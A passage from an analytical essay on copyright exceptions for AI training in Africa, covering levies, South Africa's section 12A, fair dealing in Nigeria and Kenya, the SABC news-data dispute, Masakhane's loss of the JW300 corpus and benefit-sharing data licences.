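The levy could raise very little for each work. If it were 1 per cent and the corpus held one million works, a start-up with revenue of 2 million rand would pay 20,000 rand, or 2 cents a work, while a company with revenue of 1 billion rand would pay 10 rand a work. Artists would notice the money only if the biggest companies contributed, and most of those are abroad. Mareka accepts that the country where a developer is based would have to enforce the levy.

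Someone would also have to distribute the money. Collecting societies do this for royalties, but Mareka doubts that those in Botswana and South Africa have the technical ability to detect when developers train on their members' works. Botswana's society concentrates on music, although writing and pictures were essential to systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The society cut the share of royalties it keeps for administration from 47 per cent in 2013 to at most 30 per cent in 2024. South Africa's societies have had governance problems. Methods for tracing an output to particular works also remain unproven.

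A levy would be compatible with most of what Rens wants, and would make a training exception easier to defend as a limited deprivation of property. Miggels, who supports fair use, would encourage training where safeguards and a payment system exist. The 2023 submission does not discuss payment, and the Bill's royalty sections would not provide it, because they give authors a share of what others earn from their copyright, and a developer who relies on fair use pays no royalty.

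### The 2025 paper and the substitution test

Rens had raised concern for African artists before 2025. In *Generative AI and sustainable creativity*, Rens, Msipa and Hlomani (2023) warned that generative AI threatened the livelihoods of creative people in Africa and would prevent countries from developing through their creative industries. In response, they argued against copyright in AI output. They dealt with training in a separate brief.

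According to Research ICT Africa's summary of the 2025 paper, Rens treats training as part of the harm. He argues that generative AI uses copyright works as training data and gives people cheap reproductions of creative work, which threatens the demand for human artists. He observes that AI companies keep claiming fair use or fair dealing to avoid compensating thousands of artists. He calls for clear disclosure of AI-generated work and for reforms that suit African countries. Nothing in the summary indicates that he has withdrawn his support for a training exception, but the companies he criticises rely on the same doctrine that he urged Parliament to adopt. His two positions are consistent only if section 12A would exclude those companies, which depends mostly on its substitution factor.

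If artists sued the developer of an image generator trained on 100 million pictures and sold by subscription, a court applying section 12A would have to consider how far the developer's act replaces a copied picture in its market. The developer would argue that the act is only copying the picture into a corpus, which takes no customers away from the picture. Artists would answer that the developer makes the copies to sell competing pictures, and that a court cannot separate the copying from the sales. The *Bartz* judge's reasoning favours the developer, while the *Kadrey* judge's favours artists who can prove their losses.

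The artists' argument fits the South African ruling better. The Constitutional Court upheld section 12A because the section deprives owners of only a limited amount, and Myburgh notes that the judges read the substitution factor as narrowing fair use. The factor would narrow fair use very little if a developer could take most of the market for commissioned illustration and still pass the test. The image generator would therefore probably fail, at least where customers buy its pictures instead of an illustrator's. A language model that people use mainly to translate and summarise has a better case, although it too may take work from translators and copywriters.

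An illustrator bringing such a case would first have to show that the developer had copied her work. Rens writes in his 2025 paper that this is difficult because AI companies have begun to treat their training sets as trade secrets. Unless the law requires them to disclose what they used, she may never reach the substitution test.

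## What the law means for African AI developers and researchers

In their 2023 brief on AI research, Rens and colleagues argued that models trained in the Global North leave Africa out, so African countries should expressly authorise AI training in their copyright laws. Language is the clearest example. Rens and Hlomani told the provincial parliament that developers had trained ChatGPT on inputs such as "most of the Internet in English", while many African languages with millions of speakers have little digital text.

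Researchers who try to fill this gap soon have to deal with copyright owners. Chijioke Okorie, a copyright scholar, and Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist, both at the University of Pretoria, have studied African natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce language. They report in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (2024) that state institutions, public broadcasters and commercial news services hold much of the valuable material in local languages, and that many of them hope to earn money from it.

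### A university and a broadcaster's news

For several years before 2023, Marivate's research group asked the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the country's public broadcaster, for permission to train programs on text, audio and video from its news website. The programs would sort news by topic, translate it, pick out the names of people and places, and label parts of speech. The SABC had not given permission by January 2023, when a former board member suggested at a conference that its staff may have been afraid of giving away future revenue, since the SABC got about 80 per cent of its income from commercial sources and 3 per cent from the state.

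The group sent the SABC a written proposal that April. The SABC was then willing to grant a free licence, but wanted to own any translations made with the resulting tools and any labelled datasets that could be sold. The researchers had planned to release their data and models for others to use.

Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, argues that the group needs no licence. Okorie accepts that training involves copying, so the group must rely on fair dealing for research. No South African or Nigerian court has decided what "research" means in this exception, and Okorie turns to Canada for guidance. In *CCH v Law Society*, a 2004 case about a law library's photocopies, the Supreme Court of Canada gave the word a "large and liberal" meaning that included the work of lawyers in private practice. In 2012 the same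 court extended it to shoppers listening to song previews before buying. A university project on language models fits easily within that meaning, though Canadian decisions do not bind African courts.

Okorie assesses fairness using the four factors familiar from American law. The project is non-commercial and would help languages neglected in technology. The works are news in African languages, and the public benefits when news spreads widely. The group would copy whole items, but Okorie gives this little weight because training usually requires whole items. On the market factor, a labelled dataset does not substitute for watching the news. Okorie adds that the researchers have no adequate source of copyright-free text, and that they would credit the SABC and link to its site.

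The SABC could reply that it hopes to sell licences for AI training. Okorie accepts that such a market could exist, but thinks a public broadcaster should not exploit it at the expense of research, because the broadcaster has a legal duty to make its content available to the public. A judge might question this part of the argument. A broadcaster that depends on commercial income has good reason to sell what it can, and in its proposal, the group mentions automating news production, which is the SABC's own business.

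Releasing the dataset creates another difficulty. Okorie relies on a licence that would restrict the data to research, but the proposal promises a "permissive licence", which usually lets almost anyone use the data for almost anything. If the dataset contained the articles, a company could copy them instead of paying the SABC. The group would be safer taking Okorie's closing advice and choosing a licence that allows non-commercial research.

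Okorie's conclusion also covers more than the 1978 Act seems to allow. Fair dealing for research covers broadcasts but not films or sound recordings, and Okorie says the SABC's video and audio could qualify as films and sound recordings. A researcher who saves a radio bulletin to transcribe it has copied a sound recording, even if she wants only the words. The group therefore has a good defence for written articles but a doubtful one for audio and video, unless a court treats the clips simply as broadcasts.

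Rens finds the present law unclear, but Okorie says that training at a public university does not infringe copyright, and that fair use under section 12A, if it becomes law, would strengthen this conclusion. Okorie does not decide whether the same is true for researchers outside public institutions, whom Rens also wants to protect. Okorie interprets the Act better on written news, but Rens seems closer to how the law works in practice, because the group spent years asking for permission instead of relying on fair dealing. A university's lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit by relying on Canadian cases.

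A clear exception would let the researchers copy what the SABC had put on its website, but it would not oblige the SABC to hand over old tapes from its archive. The broadcaster could still demand ownership of the datasets in return for those tapes. Without such an agreement, any copyright in the labelled data would belong to the researchers who made it, or to the university if they made it as employees.

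### Nigeria and Kenya

Okorie reaches the same conclusion for a Nigerian university that uses news from the Nigerian Television Authority. But fair dealing differs between the countries, and the differences matter more to companies than to universities.

| | South Africa, 1978 Act | Nigeria, 2022 Act | Kenya, 2001 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | "Research" | "Non-commercial research" | "Scientific research" |
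| List of purposes | Closed | Open, with 18 examples | Closed, though a 2014 ruling may have loosened it |
| Source of the fairness test | Court decisions | Four factors in the Act | Six factors from the 2014 ruling |

A Nigerian team can read in the 2022 Act what a judge must consider, but the Act also narrowed fair dealing from any research to non-commercial research. Okorie expects commercial research to fail before a court considers fairness. A start-up in Lagos could argue that the Act's list of permitted purposes is open, but it would be asking a judge to restore what the legislature had just removed. A small company training a Yoruba model in Nigeria may therefore be worse off than it would be under South Africa's closed list, even though Nigeria has the kind of open list that Rens recommends.

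*The Right to Research and Copyright Law in Kenya* (Koros, Kitili and colleagues, 2023), a study from Strathmore University in Nairobi, found that Kenya's Copyright Act defines neither "fair" nor "scientific research", and concluded that it is therefore unclear whether the Act permits text and data mining. The guidelines of Kenya's research regulator define scientific research broadly enough to include marketing surveys and opinion polls. A court would not have to use that definition in a copyright case, but it would help a developer.

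Kenyan researchers also have a useful precedent from 2014, when the Supreme Court heard a dispute over a rule requiring digital television companies to carry free-to-air broadcasters' channels. The court used six factors from *CCH*, the Canadian case on which Okorie relies, and held that retransmitting the channels was fair dealing. A scholar cited by Koros and colleagues thinks this approach binds Kenya's lower courts, although it conflicts with the wording of the Act. Okorie's argument would therefore start from a stronger position in Kenya than in South Africa or Nigeria.

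Koros and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who work with data and technology. Eleven named the Data Protection Act as a law that promotes learning, research and technology, while only six named the Copyright Act. The researchers chose whom to ask, so the figures are weak evidence about Kenyan developers in general. They also do not show whether anyone gave up a project for fear of a lawsuit, and Rens's argument about uncertainty depends on that happening.

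In March 2026 the Kenya Copyright Board invited comments on a draft law that would go some way towards what Rens and colleagues want. It has a section on text and data analysis, though HapaKenya's *Copyright Bill 2026 aims to overhaul of intellectual property laws in Kenya* (2026) reports that this covers only non-commercial research. EIFL, a library organisation, and the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance, a research centre, welcomed the section in *Kenya Copyright and Related Rights Bill, 2026* (2026), but warned that the draft might close the list of fair dealing purposes, which an earlier draft had left open. Zambia's draft law also includes an exception for text and data mining, but would abolish fair dealing, according to EIFL's *Kenya and Zambia consult on copyright* (2026). Zambian researchers might need that more general rule for future technologies.

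CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*, a 2026 survey from a Strathmore research centre, examined the AI strategies of the African Union and seven countries: Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Nigeria, Zambia, Kenya and Lesotho. All of them treat intellectual property as important to innovation, but most do not deal with training data, licensing or the ownership of AI output. The survey covered only strategies that mention intellectual property or related reforms, so governments outside the sample may have given these questions even less thought. The African Union's strategy lists copyright violations as a risk of generative AI and suggests that member states review their laws.

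In March 2026, the University of Pretoria and Penguide Advisory published a wider legal survey, the *State of intellectual property governance of artificial intelligence in Africa Report*. It covers ten countries: Cameroon, Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The report examines whether these countries' existing laws are clear and adequate for building and using AI, the point on which Okorie and Rens disagree.

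### How Masakhane lost the JW300 corpus

Masakhane is a network of more than 2,000 African researchers who work together on language technology. It used a collection of texts in 343 languages, called JW300, for machine translation. The researchers Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić had compiled JW300 from Jehovah's Witnesses publications. According to Okorie, Masakhane used it to develop 45 models that translate from English into 32 African languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses refused to license the collection, and Masakhane and other African researchers had to stop using it. Okorie and Marivate say the loss greatly affected work on African languages.

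This case supports an exception because one organisation could take away text in hundreds of languages, many of them with few other digital sources. Rens's argument about the cost of tracing owners does not explain the loss, since the researchers knew whom to ask and the owner refused. A levy paid to owners would have helped only if the law had also removed their right to refuse.

It is less certain that the researchers were legally obliged to stop. Much of Okorie's reasoning would protect a public university that used the corpus for non-commercial research. But part of it depends on a public broadcaster's duty to make its content available, and a religious organisation has no such duty. Masakhane's members also live in many countries. Koros and colleagues note that Ghana has no specific exception for research and permits only personal use, so a defence that works in South Africa may fail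 in Ghana. A network that shares one corpus needs similar exceptions in all its members' countries, which no single parliament can enact.

### Who profits from open data

If copyright owners refuse permission, researchers can collect new material instead. The MakerereNLP project produced text and speech datasets for languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, partly from volunteers who donated recordings of their voices. It released them under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use the data, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Okorie and Marivate point out that a company could build a product from the recordings and sell it to the people who donated them.

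Other standard licences do not solve the problem. One waives all the owner's rights, so users need not name the source. Another forbids commercial use, but an owner can hardly tell whether a company has trained a model on the data. Under any licence that treats all users alike, a foreign technology company gets the same permission as a start-up in Kampala and usually has far more money to make use of it.

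The concern is awkward for anyone who also wants free use of the SABC's news, because researchers would be using a broadcaster's work without a licence while asking others to accept conditions before using theirs. Okorie can defend both positions by treating non-commercial research differently from business. It is harder to defend both under the wider exception that Rens favours, which would also cover companies.

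The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which Okorie and Melissa Omino discussed in a 2025 article, gives broad permission to users in developing countries. Users in richer countries are expected to share benefits with the communities that supplied the data. The Esethu framework, first applied to a collection of isiXhosa speech, similarly gives African users easier terms, and fees from outside companies are meant to pay for more data. Licences like these have to define carefully who counts as a local user, or a foreign company could get the easier terms by working through an African subsidiary.

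### What a licence can control

These conditions work only if the user needs permission. A copyright licence allows something that would otherwise infringe, so copyright law does not require a user to follow the conditions if an exception already makes the copying lawful.

Suppose a community group in Kano records Hausa speech and publishes it under NOODL. A Nigerian university using the recordings for non-commercial research probably does not need the licence, but a Nigerian company using them to build a voice assistant for sale probably does. A company that trains its model in the United States would rely on American fair use, whatever Nigerian law provides. Keeping Nigeria's exceptions narrow would therefore do little to protect the group from the company training in the United States, and might mainly hold back the Nigerian one.

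The group could also use a contract. If users must accept its terms before downloading the recordings, they may owe the group payment even where copyright law requires none. But the contract binds only those who accept it, so it doesn't bind someone who gets the files from a third party. Okorie notes that labelled data may not be original enough for copyright, so for some datasets a contract is the only protection.

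Legislatures can weaken such contracts. Kenya's 2025 draft law would have made contract terms unenforceable if they restricted uses allowed by certain exceptions. The 2026 draft keeps this safeguard for private use, education and computer programs, but not for text and data analysis. EIFL and the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance want the safeguard to cover every exception. That would help a university when a news site's terms forbid text mining, but it could also free users of African datasets from conditions like NOODL's whenever an exception covered their use. Limiting the safeguard to non-commercial research would help the university and still hold companies to their contracts.

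People who donate recordings have some protection outside copyright, because a voice can be personal information. Kenya's Data Protection Act, for example, allows further use of personal data for research only if that use is compatible with the original purpose of collection. This may protect the speakers' privacy, but it does not give them a share of a company's profits. A group that wants income can withhold some of its work and charge for access, since no copyright exception obliges it to publish. Ghana NLP, which works on Ghanaian languages, offers some of its tools commercially and makes other resources available to all researchers.
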